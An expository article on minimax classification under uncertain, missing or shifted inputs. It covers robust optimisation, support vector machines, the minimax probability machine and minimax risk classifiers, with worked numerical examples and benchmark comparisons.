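# Minimax Classification under Uncertain, Missing or Shifted Inputs

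## What does it mean to choose a classifier for the worst case?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a class, such as an email to spam or legitimate mail, or a tissue sample to benign or malignant. Engineers usually fit the rule to past examples and hope that future inputs will resemble them. In minimax classification, the designer specifies a set of ways the data might differ from those examples, finds each candidate classifier's highest loss over that set, and chooses the classifier for which this worst-case loss is smallest.

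Researchers brought the approach to machine learning around 2001 from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that developed in the 1990s around problems such as bridge design and production planning. They have since applied it to noisy measurements, features that become unavailable after training, changes in the mix of inputs, and small deliberate changes to inputs that cause neural networks to make errors.

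### Linear classifiers, margin and hinge loss

Much of the theory concerns linear classifiers with two classes. The input x is a list of numbers and the label y is +1 or -1. The classifier has a vector w, with one weight for each number in x, and an offset b. It outputs sign(w·x + b). The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, with one class predicted on each side.

The margin of an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. Suppose a monitor classifies machines from scaled temperature and vibration readings, with w = (2, 1), b = -4 and y = +1 for a faulty machine. A faulty machine with readings (3, 1) has margin 6 + 1 - 4 = 3. One with readings (2, 0.5) has margin 0.5, which is correct but close to the boundary. One with readings (1, 1) has margin -1, so the monitor misses the fault.

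The natural goal is to minimise the number of mistakes, but Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski point out in *Robust Optimization* that this problem is computationally intractable. The usual substitute is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - margin), which equals 0, 0.5 and 2 for the three machines above. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never below the number of mistakes. The total is also far easier to minimise because it is a convex function of w and b, meaning that its graph never bends downwards.

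A support vector machine, or SVM, is the linear classifier that minimises

λ‖w‖² + the sum of the hinge losses on the training examples,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The distance from a point to the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖ (with a minus sign if the point is on the wrong side), so a short w with margins of at least 1 leaves a wide gap between the classes. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, trace the method to work of 1992, with roots in the 1960s. In its standard form the SVM takes the training data at face value.

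### The game against an adversary

To drop that assumption, let D stand for the data or the distribution that the classifier will actually meet, and let U, the uncertainty set, contain every D that the designer wants to guard against. Write L(w, b; D) for the loss. The general problem is

minimise over (w, b) the maximum over D in U of L(w, b; D).

If U has a single member, this is ordinary training. Otherwise it is a game in which the designer picks w and b, and then an imagined adversary picks the most harmful D that the rules allow. There need not be a real attacker. Xu and colleagues mention spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter, but also image classifiers whose answer should not change when a picture changes slightly, and real-time systems whose new measurements are less accurate than the training data.

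Most of the differences between minimax methods come from what the adversary may choose.

- **The class distributions.** The designer knows a few summary facts about each class, and the adversary picks any distributions that agree with them. The minimax probability machine, which uses only means and covariances, belongs here.
- **The value of each data point.** A recorded temperature of 20.0 might stand for anything between 19.5 and 20.5, and the adversary picks the true value.
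- **Which features survive.** The adversary deletes some of the inputs after training, up to a fixed number.
- **How often each kind of input occurs.** The adversary changes the mix, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

Enlarging U never lowers the worst-case loss and may raise it. If the adversary had no limits, it could make any fixed classifier wrong every time, so the criterion would rank all classifiers equally.

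The error that can be guaranteed also depends on whether the classifier is chosen before or after the failure is known. Suppose one monitor reads only temperature and another reads only vibration. Each errs 5% of the time when its sensor works and 40% when it does not, and exactly one sensor will fail. An operator who could choose a monitor after seeing which sensor failed would have an error of 5%, but a designer who must choose beforehand can guarantee only that the error will be at most 40%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, constructed a similar optimisation problem that has a solution for every possible value of the data but no single solution that works for all of them. Minimax classification is like the designer's problem because w and b must be chosen before the new data arrive.

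### A worked example: the failing sensor

In another invented example, two monitors rely on the same sensor to different degrees. Classifier A errs on 2% of cases in normal running and 40% if the sensor fails. Classifier B relies less on the sensor, and errs on 6% normally and 10% after a failure. A's worst-case error rate is 40% and B's is 10%, so B is the minimax choice.

Someone who minimises expected error needs one more number, the probability p that the sensor has failed when a case comes in. The expected errors, in per cent, are

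A: 2(1 - p) + 40p = 2 + 38p
B: 6(1 - p) + 10p = 6 + 4p

and A is better whenever 34p < 4, that is, whenever p is below 4/34 or about 12%. If the sensor is down 1% of the time, A errs on 2.38% of cases and B on 6.04%. The minimax designer would then be accepting about two and a half times as many mistakes in exchange for protection against a rare event.

She never had to estimate p because each classifier's expected error is a straight line in p, so it is largest at either p = 0 or p = 1. The worst case over every failure probability is therefore the same as the worst case over the two outcomes. Here both classifiers are at their worst at p = 1, so the minimax choice is the one she would make if she were certain that the sensor had failed.

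Under the minimax criterion, performance outside the worst case does not affect the choice, however common other conditions are. Suppose a third classifier, C, has a 9% error rate whether or not the sensor works. Its worst-case error is one percentage point lower than B's, so C is now the minimax choice, even though its error is 50% higher than B's when the sensor works. C would have a lower expected error than B only if the sensor were broken more than 75% of the time.

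Partial knowledge of p can change which classifier to choose. If maintenance records justify the claim that p is at most 5%, the worst expected error is 3.9% for A and 6.2% for B, so A is the better choice. This is still a minimax choice, but the worst case is taken over a set of probabilities instead of a set of events.

Planning for the worst case instead of using probabilities can be sensible when the requirements for a probabilistic approach aren't met. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, that approach requires that the uncertainty really be random, that the modeller can identify its distribution, or at least a narrow family that contains it, and that the user be content with a guarantee that holds only with high probability. They illustrate the last requirement by comparing a lottery with a pension fund. A person who plays the lottery every week for decades can rely on the law of large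 numbers, but she has only one pension. By the same reasoning, an average is more useful to someone who operates ten thousand monitored machines than to someone who owns one.

### Origins in robust optimisation

The mathematics behind these methods comes from linear programming, which means choosing a vector w to minimise a linear function c·w subject to linear constraints a·w ≤ d. Planners use linear programs to allocate materials, labour and money, so in this paragraph w represents whatever the planner controls, not the classifier's weights. The coefficients in a come from measurements and forecasts, but planners traditionally treated them as exact.

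Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a company that makes drugs from an active agent, which it can extract from either of two raw materials. At the listed potencies, the best plan is to buy only the second material, for a profit of $8,820. But the potency of the second material varies by 2% either way, compared with 0.5% for the first. If the second material's potency is 2% low, output of the drug falls by 2% and profit falls by 21%, to $6,929. The plan that is best in the worst case uses only the first material and guarantees a profit of $8,295, about 6% less than $8,820. As with classifiers A and B, the option that appears best relies on the less dependable input.

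This also happens outside toy problems. In a study of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard test library, Ben-Tal and colleagues report that errors of 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients could violate a constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the problems. Protecting against errors ten times as large worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem they studied.

The remedy is to solve the robust counterpart, a version of the optimisation problem whose constraints must hold for every member of the uncertainty set. If the objective is also uncertain, the robust counterpart minimises its largest value over the set. A. L. Soyster studied a version of this for linear programs in 1973, but little work followed until about 1997, when several groups took up the subject independently. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, fitted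 linear equations whose coefficients were unknown but bounded, and minimised the worst-case error. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, set out a general theory.

Their opening example is a truss, a framework of thin bars that must carry a load at its tip. They measured its flexibility under load, so lower values mean a stiffer structure. The design that was optimal for the intended load scored 1 under that load, but more than 3,360 under a force one tenth as large applied elsewhere. The robust design scored 1.0024 under the intended load and no more than 1.003 under any of the small stray forces.

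In that case, protecting against the worst case barely worsened the result. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attribute this to practical problems often having many nearly optimal solutions. The usual method picks a solution at the edge of that region, where a small change in the data does great harm, while the robust counterpart picks one further inside. Protection may worsen performance much more in a classification problem. In the sensor example, it tripled the error rate in normal running.

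### From an ellipsoid to a cone

In a robust counterpart, a constraint must hold for every coefficient vector in a continuous set, so it amounts to infinitely many constraints. For an important family of sets, these reduce to a single constraint, as Ben-Tal and colleagues show in a few lines.

Start from the constraint a·w ≤ d, and suppose that a may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around a nominal value a₀. Any ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball, so every permitted a has the form

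a = a₀ + Pu, with ‖u‖ ≤ 1,

where the matrix P fixes the ellipsoid's shape and size. Substitute this into the left-hand side:

a·w = a₀·w + u·(Pᵀw).

The designer controls w and the adversary controls u. Since u has length at most 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that u·(Pᵀw) is at most ‖Pᵀw‖, and the adversary reaches that value by pointing u in the direction of Pᵀw. The constraint therefore holds for every a in the ellipsoid exactly when it holds for this worst one:

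a₀·w + ‖Pᵀw‖ ≤ d.

For example, suppose a₀ = (1, 1), a can lie anywhere within distance 0.1 of a₀, and w = (3, 4), which has length 5. The left-hand side of the constraint is 7 at a₀, and the adversary can raise it to at most 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.5, by choosing a = (1.06, 1.08). If d = 7.2, this w satisfies the constraint at a₀ but violates it in the worst case.

The new constraint contains a Euclidean norm, which turns the problem from a linear program into a second-order cone program. Such a program has a linear objective and constraints that bound a norm by a linear function. It is named after the cone-shaped set of pairs (v, t) with ‖v‖ ≤ t. Linear programs are a special case, and Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues (1998) note in *Applications of Second-Order Cone Programming* that convex quadratic programs are too. These have a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and training an SVM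 is one example.

The shape of the uncertainty set affects both the strength of the protection and the type of problem. If each coefficient could move by 0.1 independently, the set would be a box and the worst value above would be 7 + 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 7.7. The problem would remain a linear program, but the adversary could push every coefficient to its worst value at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called Soyster's model extremely conservative for the same reason. An ellipsoid does not allow all the coefficients to reach their worst values together. El Ghaoui's 2002 workshop talk, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, showed that a constraint of the same form results if a follows a Gaussian distribution and the original constraint must hold with a probability of, say, 95%.

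The step to classification is short. For a classifier the unknowns are w and b, and the data point x supplies the coefficients. Require a margin of at least 1 for every x within distance ρ of the recorded point x₀, and the same argument gives

y(w·x₀ + b) - ρ‖w‖ ≥ 1.

### Why convexity mattered

In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, so an algorithm that keeps improving its answer cannot get trapped in a poor solution. The problem stays convex when an adversary chooses the data. For each fixed data set the total hinge loss is convex in w and b, and the pointwise maximum of any collection of convex functions is also convex. The constraints preserve convexity too, because each permitted a restricts w to a half-space, and the intersection of any number of half-spaces, even infinitely many, is convex.

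Efficient interior-point algorithms for linear programs had been under development since 1984. By the late 1990s, Boyd, Crusius and Hansson reported in *Control Applications of Nonlinear Convex Programming* that versions for second-order cone programs were approaching the speed of the best linear programming codes. Engineers could therefore solve a robust counterpart in this form in practice.

Even when the problem is convex, finding the adversary's best move can be hard. Ben-Tal and colleagues give an example in which the uncertainty set is a plain box and the constraint limits a sum of absolute values. Merely checking whether one proposed solution is safe is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Modellers therefore have a reason to pick uncertainty sets that lead to solvable problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski said in 1998 that they concentrated on ellipsoids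 mainly for mathematical convenience. A minimax guarantee covers only the members of the uncertainty set, so a solution can be exact for a convenient set and still be unsuitable if that set fits the real changes poorly. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so adversarial training, the main minimax method for neural networks, lacks the assurances that convexity provides.

### Two meanings of "robust"

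Statisticians used the word "robust" before optimisers did, and with a different meaning. In robust statistics, a field that Peter Huber and Frank Hampel did much to shape, a method is robust if its result hardly changes when a small part of the data is badly wrong. For example, the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1000 is 3, while the mean is 202. If 1000 is a typing error, the median is the robust summary.

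A worst-case criterion can give great weight to a suspect figure that barely affects the median. Suppose an adversary may pick any of those five numbers, and we want to choose a single value that minimizes the largest possible distance from the adversary's pick. The minimax answer is 500.5, halfway between 1 and 1000, so the suspect figure of 1000 almost entirely determines the result.

Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues developed a worst-case method for fitting equations in 1997, the same year as El Ghaoui and Lebret. *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* distinguishes this method from robust estimation on the ground that the older methods put no explicit limit on the size of the errors. Xu and colleagues also distinguish the two approaches by purpose. In their account, robust statistics mostly measures how sensitive a given method is, for instance through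 Hampel's influence function, which records the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, while robust optimisation turns a given method into a new one with protection built in. The SVM is arguably robust in both senses. Xu and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Christmann and Steinwart that its influence function is finite, and they derive the SVM as the solution of a worst-case problem.

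## What can be guaranteed when only the means and covariances are known?

A hospital may know the average and spread of each blood measurement, and which measurements rise and fall together, both for patients with a disease and for patients without it. These facts do not determine the distributions. Readings with a given average and spread might follow a bell curve, or nearly all of them might equal one value, with a few far away.

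*Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2001) assumes that an adversary can choose any distributions that match the known mean and covariance of each class. The minimax probability machine (MPM) is the linear classifier that minimizes the larger of the two classes' worst-case errors. This larger error also bounds the error on any mixture of the classes, so a hospital using the MPM to detect a disease does not need to know how common the disease is.

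### How much can lie beyond a threshold?

Write m₊ and Σ₊ for the mean and covariance matrix of class +1, and m₋ and Σ₋ for those of class -1. A covariance matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. A linear classifier reduces every input to one number, the score w·x + b. Whatever distribution the inputs of class +1 follow, their scores have mean w·m₊ + b and standard deviation

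σ₊(w) = √(wᵀΣ₊w),

and the same holds for class -1 with its own mean and covariance. The classifier errs on class +1 when a score falls below zero, so the adversary's task is to push as much of the distribution as possible past a threshold without altering its mean or standard deviation.

There is an exact limit to what the adversary can do. Let s be a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let t > 0 be the threshold. For any c ≥ 0, whenever s reaches t, the square (s + c)² is at least (t + c)². The average of (s + c)² is σ² + c², so this can happen with probability at most

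(σ² + c²) / (t + c)².

The bound holds for every c, and c = σ²/t makes it smallest. Substituting this value gives

Pr(s ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²) = 1/(1 + d²), with d = t/σ.

Here d is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. The bound is a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. No one can improve it without further information, because it is attained by a two-point distribution with probability 1/(1 + d²) at t and the rest at -σ²/t.

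Lanckriet and colleagues started from a more general theorem by Isii, which Bertsimas and Sethuraman had extended. The theorem gives the same formula for vectors, with d as the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the nearest point of the region in question. Mahalanobis distance measures distance in each direction in units of the distribution's standard deviation in that direction. For the region on one side of a flat boundary, d is the mean score's distance from zero divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

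### From the bound to a classifier

Suppose the designer wants an accuracy of at least α on both classes. The worst-case error 1/(1 + d²) is at most 1 - α exactly when d is at least κ = √(α/(1 - α)). This gives two constraints:

w·m₊ + b ≥ κσ₊(w)

-(w·m₋ + b) ≥ κσ₋(w).

Both class means must lie on their own side of the boundary, at least κ standard deviations away. Since κ increases with α, the designer can maximise κ instead. Adding the constraints removes b:

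w·(m₊ - m₋) ≥ κ(σ₊(w) + σ₋(w)).

Multiplying w by a positive number scales both sides equally, so nothing is lost by fixing w·(m₊ - m₋) at 1. The largest possible κ is then 1/(σ₊(w) + σ₋(w)), and the problem becomes

minimise σ₊(w) + σ₋(w) subject to w·(m₊ - m₋) = 1.

Each standard deviation is the Euclidean norm of a matrix times w, so this is a second-order cone program. Lanckriet and colleagues report that solving it takes about as much computation as training an SVM. At the optimum both constraints hold with equality, which fixes the offset at b = κσ₊(w) - w·m₊. The error on each class is guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 + κ²). If the two class means coincide, no w satisfies the constraint, and the method gives no useful classifier.

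If a single feature has mean 0 in class -1, mean 4 in class +1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both, the constraint 4w = 1 gives w = 1/4. The standard deviations of the two classes' scores then add up to 1/2, so κ = 2. The offset is b = 2 × 1/4 - 1 = -1/2, which puts the threshold at x = 2, halfway between the means. The error is guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

The adversary reaches that figure by placing one fifth of class -1 at x = 2 and four fifths at x = -0.5. The mean is 0.4 - 0.4 = 0 and the variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as required. If points on the boundary count as errors, the classifier is wrong on 20% of the class. If they don't, the adversary can move the point at 2 slightly further out and still cause an error just under 20%.

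### Two ellipsoids that touch

The journal version, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), also describes the problem geometrically. The points within Mahalanobis distance κ of a class mean form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the direction in which the class varies most. As κ increases from 0, both ellipsoids grow. The optimal κ is the value at which they first touch, and the MPM boundary is the flat surface that touches both at that point. In the one-dimensional example, the ellipsoids are the intervals from -κ to κ and from 4 - κ to 4 + κ, which meet at x = 2 when κ = 2.

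This links the MPM to the robust linear programs of the 1990s. If the ellipsoids do not overlap, a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly even when an adversary can move each input anywhere inside its class's ellipsoid. The MPM therefore tolerates the largest such ellipsoids. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) uses the same dual problem of finding the smallest κ for which the two uncertainty sets intersect.

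The minimax probability machine (MPM) places its boundary farther from the mean of the class with the wider spread. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine*, constructed two classes with means of -1 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 along the first feature. The MPM threshold is 0.333, which is 1.333 from the mean of the compact class and 2.667 from the other. Each distance is κ = 4/3 times that class's standard deviation, which guarantees an error of at most 36%.

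### Gaussian classes and Fisher's discriminant

If the designer knows that both classes are Gaussian, the scores are Gaussian too, and the probability of a score beyond the threshold falls much faster as the threshold moves away from the class mean. An accuracy of α now requires κ = Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This κ also increases with α, so, as Lanckriet and colleagues observe, the optimisation yields the same w and b as before and only the guaranteed accuracy changes.

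| κ | Worst-case error, any distribution | Error on Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.003% |

To guarantee 99% accuracy, each class mean must be about 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary if the classes are Gaussian, and 9.95 if only their means and covariances are known.

Fisher's discriminant, a much older method, also uses only means and covariances. It minimises the sum of the variances, σ₊(w)² + σ₋(w)², subject to the same constraint on w, whereas the MPM minimises the sum of the standard deviations. The two methods give the same direction when the covariance matrices are equal or proportional, and may differ otherwise. Squaring turns Fisher's problem into least squares, which is why Fisher's method is widely used. El Ghaoui objected that Fisher's criterion has no clear probabilistic meaning and gives no clear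 way to set b. The MPM provides both and takes about as much computation as an SVM, although least squares takes less.

### Curved boundaries

Some classes cannot be separated well by any flat surface. A standard remedy is to map each input x to a vector φ(x) with more entries, for instance by adding squares and products of the features, and to train a linear classifier on these vectors. A flat boundary among the mapped vectors corresponds to a curved one among the original inputs. The mapped vectors can have infinitely many entries, but many methods need only their inner products, which a kernel function K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) computes without constructing the vectors themselves.

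The MPM can be written in terms of kernels. The designer can split w into a combination of the mapped training points and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part doesn't affect the estimated means or variances of the scores, so it can be dropped. This leaves one coefficient per training point, and every quantity in the problem is a sum of kernel values. The problem is still a second-order cone program. Lanckriet and colleagues tested it with the Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

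### Guaranteed and measured accuracy

They ran the MPM on five standard data sets and averaged the results over 50 random splits, each with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. The table compares the guarantee with the measured accuracy and with the accuracy of an SVM using the same kernel. The fifth column, calculated from the published guarantees, converts each one to its κ and gives the accuracy Φ(κ) that would follow if the scores were Gaussian.

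| Data set | Kernel | Guaranteed | Measured | If scores were Gaussian | SVM, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | Linear | 80.2% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Twonorm | Gaussian | 83.6% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | Linear | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| Breast cancer | Gaussian | 92.7% | 97.3% | over 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Ionosphere | Linear | 63.3% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
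| Ionosphere | Gaussian | 89.9% | 93.0% | 99.9% | 91.5% |
| Pima diabetes | Linear | 31.2% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Pima diabetes | Gaussian | 33.0% | 74.6% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| Sonar | Linear | 62.4% | 75.1% | 90.1% | 75.9% |
| Sonar | Gaussian | 87.1% | 89.8% | 99.5% | 86.7% |

The MPM and the SVM are about equally accurate. With the Gaussian kernel, the MPM is more accurate on two data sets and the SVM on three, mostly by small amounts. So planning for the worst distribution did not reduce ordinary accuracy much here.

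In every row, the measured accuracy lies between the guarantee and the Gaussian figure. With a linear kernel, it is closer to the Gaussian figure on four of the five data sets, and on Pima diabetes it is within about one percentage point of it. Real scores seldom resemble the adversary's two-point distribution. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a score is a weighted sum of many features, and by the central limit theorem such sums are roughly Gaussian under suitable conditions.

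The Pima guarantee of 31.2% is weaker than that of a coin toss, which is right half the time on each class whatever the distributions. The guarantee falls below 50% whenever κ is below 1. A classifier with such a low guarantee may still work well, and this one got 73.8% right, but the designer has to learn that from test data.

The same gap appears with more than two classes. Kitahara, Mizuno and Nakata (2007), in *An Extension of a Minimax Approach to Multiple Classification*, found the exact worst-case problem too hard to solve, so they limited the worst-case probability of confusing any one pair of classes. On the iris data, which has three species of flower, their pairwise guarantee was 78.0% and their measured accuracy was 98.0%. Overall, the method guarantees only 56% accuracy, because an example can be confused with either of two other species and the two 22% risks may add up. They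 measured accuracy on the same data they used to fit the classifier, which tends to inflate the result.

### When the means and covariances are estimates

The bound assumes that the means and covariances are known exactly. In practice the designer estimates them from a sample, and the bound may then fail. Estimation should be hardest on the Sonar data set, which has 60 features and only 208 recordings, and its accuracy with a linear kernel falls furthest below the Gaussian figure.

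Kernels can make the problem severe. Under a Gaussian kernel, distinct training points map to linearly independent vectors, so some w gives every training example of class +1 one score and every example of class -1 another. Both estimated standard deviations are then zero, κ is infinite, and the formula gives a guaranteed accuracy of 100% on future cases, even though fitting the sample exactly guarantees nothing about new cases.

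To account for estimation error, Lanckriet and colleagues also let the adversary vary the means and covariances. Each covariance matrix may differ from its estimate by a matrix of norm at most ρ, and each mean may differ from its estimate by a Mahalanobis distance of at most ν.

The effect of the covariance error follows in one step. Changing Σ by a matrix Δ changes the variance of the scores by wᵀΔw, and the largest value this can take is ρ‖w‖². The worst-case variance is therefore

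wᵀΣw + ρ‖w‖² = wᵀ(Σ + ρI)w,

where I is the identity matrix. The designer adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the estimated covariance matrix and solves the original problem. The extra term penalises long weight vectors, much as the SVM's penalty does, and it rules out the zero variance that a kernel could otherwise produce. In the one-dimensional example, ρ = 0.25 raises each standard deviation from 1 to 1.118 and lowers κ from 2 to 1.79, so the guaranteed error rises from 20% to about 24%.

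An error in the means works differently. The adversary moves each mean ν standard deviations towards the boundary, so only κ - ν standard deviations remain. If ν is the same for both classes, the boundary does not move at all, and the worst-case error becomes

1/(1 + max(0, κ - ν)²).

El Ghaoui gives an example with κ = 2.87, which corresponds to a guaranteed error of about 11%. With ν = 1.87, the classifier stays the same, but κ falls to 1 and the bound rises to 50%, no better than random guessing. Huang and colleagues later allowed a different ν for each class, which also shifts the boundary. They suggest setting these quantities from the central limit theorem or by resampling the data.

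Fisher's discriminant has the same weakness. In *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, Kim, Magnani and Boyd (2005) showed that its worst-case version remains a convex problem for general convex sets of possible means and covariances.

Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, put a penalty on w into the objective directly. They minimise

½‖w‖² + C/(1 + κ²)

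while requiring the mean score of each class to be at least 1 from zero and at least κ standard deviations from it. The constant C sets how much weight the error bound receives. They report better predictive performance than the original on benchmark data, but their objective is not convex, and their algorithm guarantees only a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a local optimum. Adding ρI also discourages a long w and keeps the problem convex.

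### Unequal guarantees for the two classes

The MPM gives both classes the same worst-case accuracy. Huang and colleagues argued that nothing justifies this when the aim is to make few mistakes overall. Their minimum error version maximises

θα + (1 - θ)β,

where α and β are the worst-case accuracies on the two classes and θ is the proportion of examples in the first. In their constructed example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the equal-error threshold of 0.333 misclassifies 9.1% of each class if the classes are Gaussian. The minimum error threshold of 0.660 misclassifies 12.1% of the wide class and 4.8% of the compact one, for an average of 8.5%.

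On real data, the change improved the guarantees more than the test accuracy. For the breast cancer data with a linear kernel, the overall guarantee rose from 84.4% to 86.7%, while test accuracy went from 97.0% to 96.9%. The new overall guarantee combines guarantees of 77.8% for one class and 91.4% for the other.

Averaging the guarantees can also lead the designer to give up on a rare class. In the earlier example with means 0 and 4, if only 5% of examples belong to the second class, a rule that never predicts that class errs on 5% of cases, but every threshold between the two means has an average worst-case error above 10%. Under this criterion, the designer would choose a disease test that never detects the disease. For such problems, Huang and colleagues have a biased version that maximises the guarantee on the important class while keeping the guarantee on the other above a level the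 designer chooses. *The Cobb-Douglas Learning Machine* uses a formula from production economics that multiplies powers of the two accuracies. The product is zero if either accuracy is zero, so abandoning one class can never be the best choice.

These versions are somewhat less simple mathematically than the original. In the biased version, every local optimum is global, but the minimum error problem is not concave in general. Huang and colleagues solve it by trying successive values of β and solving a biased problem for each.

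Other work keeps the MPM criterion but applies it in new settings. *Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (2019) trains a neural network end to end on the MPM objective. *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (2021) replaces accuracy with measures that cannot be written as a sum over individual examples. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) uses the MPM as a simple stand-in for a complicated model near one person's case, as part of a method for advising people how to change an unfavourable decision. In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues depart from the MPM's founding worst-case assumption, which they argue may suit near-Gaussian data poorly, and build Gaussian versions of two MPM variants.

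### Minimax risk classifiers

Another line of work also optimizes for the worst case but gives the designer more choice about what to assume. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020) introduced the minimax risk classifier (MRC) in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, and Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) extended the theory in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*.

The designer starts with a list of functions Φ(x, y) of the input x and label y. One might equal the temperature reading if the machine is faulty and 0 if it is not. She computes the average τ of each function over the n training examples and gives each average an error margin λ. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of inputs and labels for which each function's expected value is within its margin of the observed average.

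Unlike the original MPM, the MRC has sampling error built in from the start. If every function takes values between -1 and 1, then for k functions of the input and two classes, the margin

λ = √(2 log(4k/δ)/n)

ensures that the true distribution belongs to the set with probability at least 1 - δ. With 100 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is about 0.042, and a hundred times as many examples would cut it to a tenth of that. The averages can also come from reweighted data, which matters when the test inputs arrive in a different mix.

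The MRC minimises the worst-case probability of error itself, without the hinge loss or any other substitute. Counting mistakes is normally intractable because a fixed prediction is either right or wrong, so its loss jumps between 0 and 1. Mazuelas and colleagues allow randomised predictions. A rule that predicts label y with probability h(y|x) errs with probability 1 - h(y|x), which is linear in h. They do not restrict the rule to any family in advance, yet the problem reduces to finding one coefficient for each function in Φ. The coefficients v minimise the convex expression

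1 - τ·v + φ(v) + λ·|v|,

where |v| is the vector of absolute values, and φ(v) is the largest value, over all inputs x and all non-empty sets C of labels, of

(the sum of Φ(x, y)·v over the labels y in C, minus 1) / the number of labels in C.

The minimum of the convex expression is the guaranteed error. An optimal rule gives each label y a probability of at least Φ(x, y)·v - φ(v). The expression's last term penalizes functions more heavily when their averages are poorly known, and often makes their coefficients zero.

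In the one-dimensional example, randomising can halve the MPM's guaranteed error. Suppose the classifier predicts the mean-0 class when x is below 0.75 and the mean-4 class when x is above 3.25, and in between predicts the mean-4 class with probability 0.4(x - 0.75). For every x, the probability of predicting the mean-4 class is at most (x + 0.5)²/12.5. Averaging this bound over any distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shows that the error on the mean-0 class is at most (1 + 0.25)/12.5 = 10%. By symmetry, the same limit holds for the mean-4 class, so the guaranteed error is 10%.

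No rule can guarantee a lower error rate, because the adversary can place a fifth of each class at x = 2, where the two are indistinguishable, and a classifier that is right about one class there is wrong about the other. But if both classes are Gaussian, the randomised rule, despite its better guarantee, errs on 5.2% of cases, more than twice the 2.3% for the plain threshold at 2.

A designer who wants to avoid random predictions can always predict the most probable label. Mazuelas and colleagues show that this at most doubles the error of the randomised rule, and in the example the guaranteed error does double, from 10% to 20%. They also compute a lower bound on the error, and report that the upper and lower bounds gave tight guarantees on practical data. How tight the bounds can be depends on the chosen functions. If the designer recorded only the mean and standard deviation of each class,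 even unlimited data would not bring the guaranteed error in the example below 10%. To lower it, she would need to add functions that rule out the adversary's distribution.

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, developed an earlier method, the maximum entropy machine, which also minimises worst-case error. They required the inputs to follow exactly the distribution seen in the training sample, and reported that the method could outperform the SVM. Mazuelas and colleagues object that a finite sample almost never matches the true distribution of inputs exactly, so the uncertainty set excludes the true distribution and the worst case over the set gives no guarantee for new data. If an MRC's margins are too small and its set excludes the true distribution, the true error can also exceed the guaranteed error, but only by an amount that depends on how far the true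 averages lie outside their margins and on the size of the coefficients.

Computation limited the use of MRCs for longer. The usual training methods for large data sets update the classifier from a few examples at a time, which works because their loss is an average over examples, but the MRC's objective contains a maximum instead. Written as a linear program, it has a constraint for every training example and every non-empty set of labels, so 10,000 examples and ten classes produce about 10 million constraints. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023) uses the fact that only some of the functions in Φ matter at the optimum.

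Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, extended this to many examples and many classes. Their algorithm solves a small version of the program with a few constraints and functions, adds those that the solution violates most, drops those no longer needed, and repeats. To find the most violated constraint for an example, it sorts the labels by score and adds them to the set one at a time until this stops helping, which avoids checking every set. They report speed-ups of up to 10 times on large data sets and about 100 times on problems with many classes. In this version, the margins are the functions' sample standard deviations multiplied by a constant that the user sets. If the user chooses that constant for accuracy rather than coverage, the computed error bound no longer has a stated probability of being true.

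## How can a classifier allow for errors in the measured data, and why does this resemble regularisation?

A laboratory often knows how accurate its instruments are, but the minimax probability machine cannot use this information because it takes only the means and covariances of whole classes. A designer can use it by letting the adversary choose the true value of each training input, within the stated accuracy, and training the classifier on the worst values.

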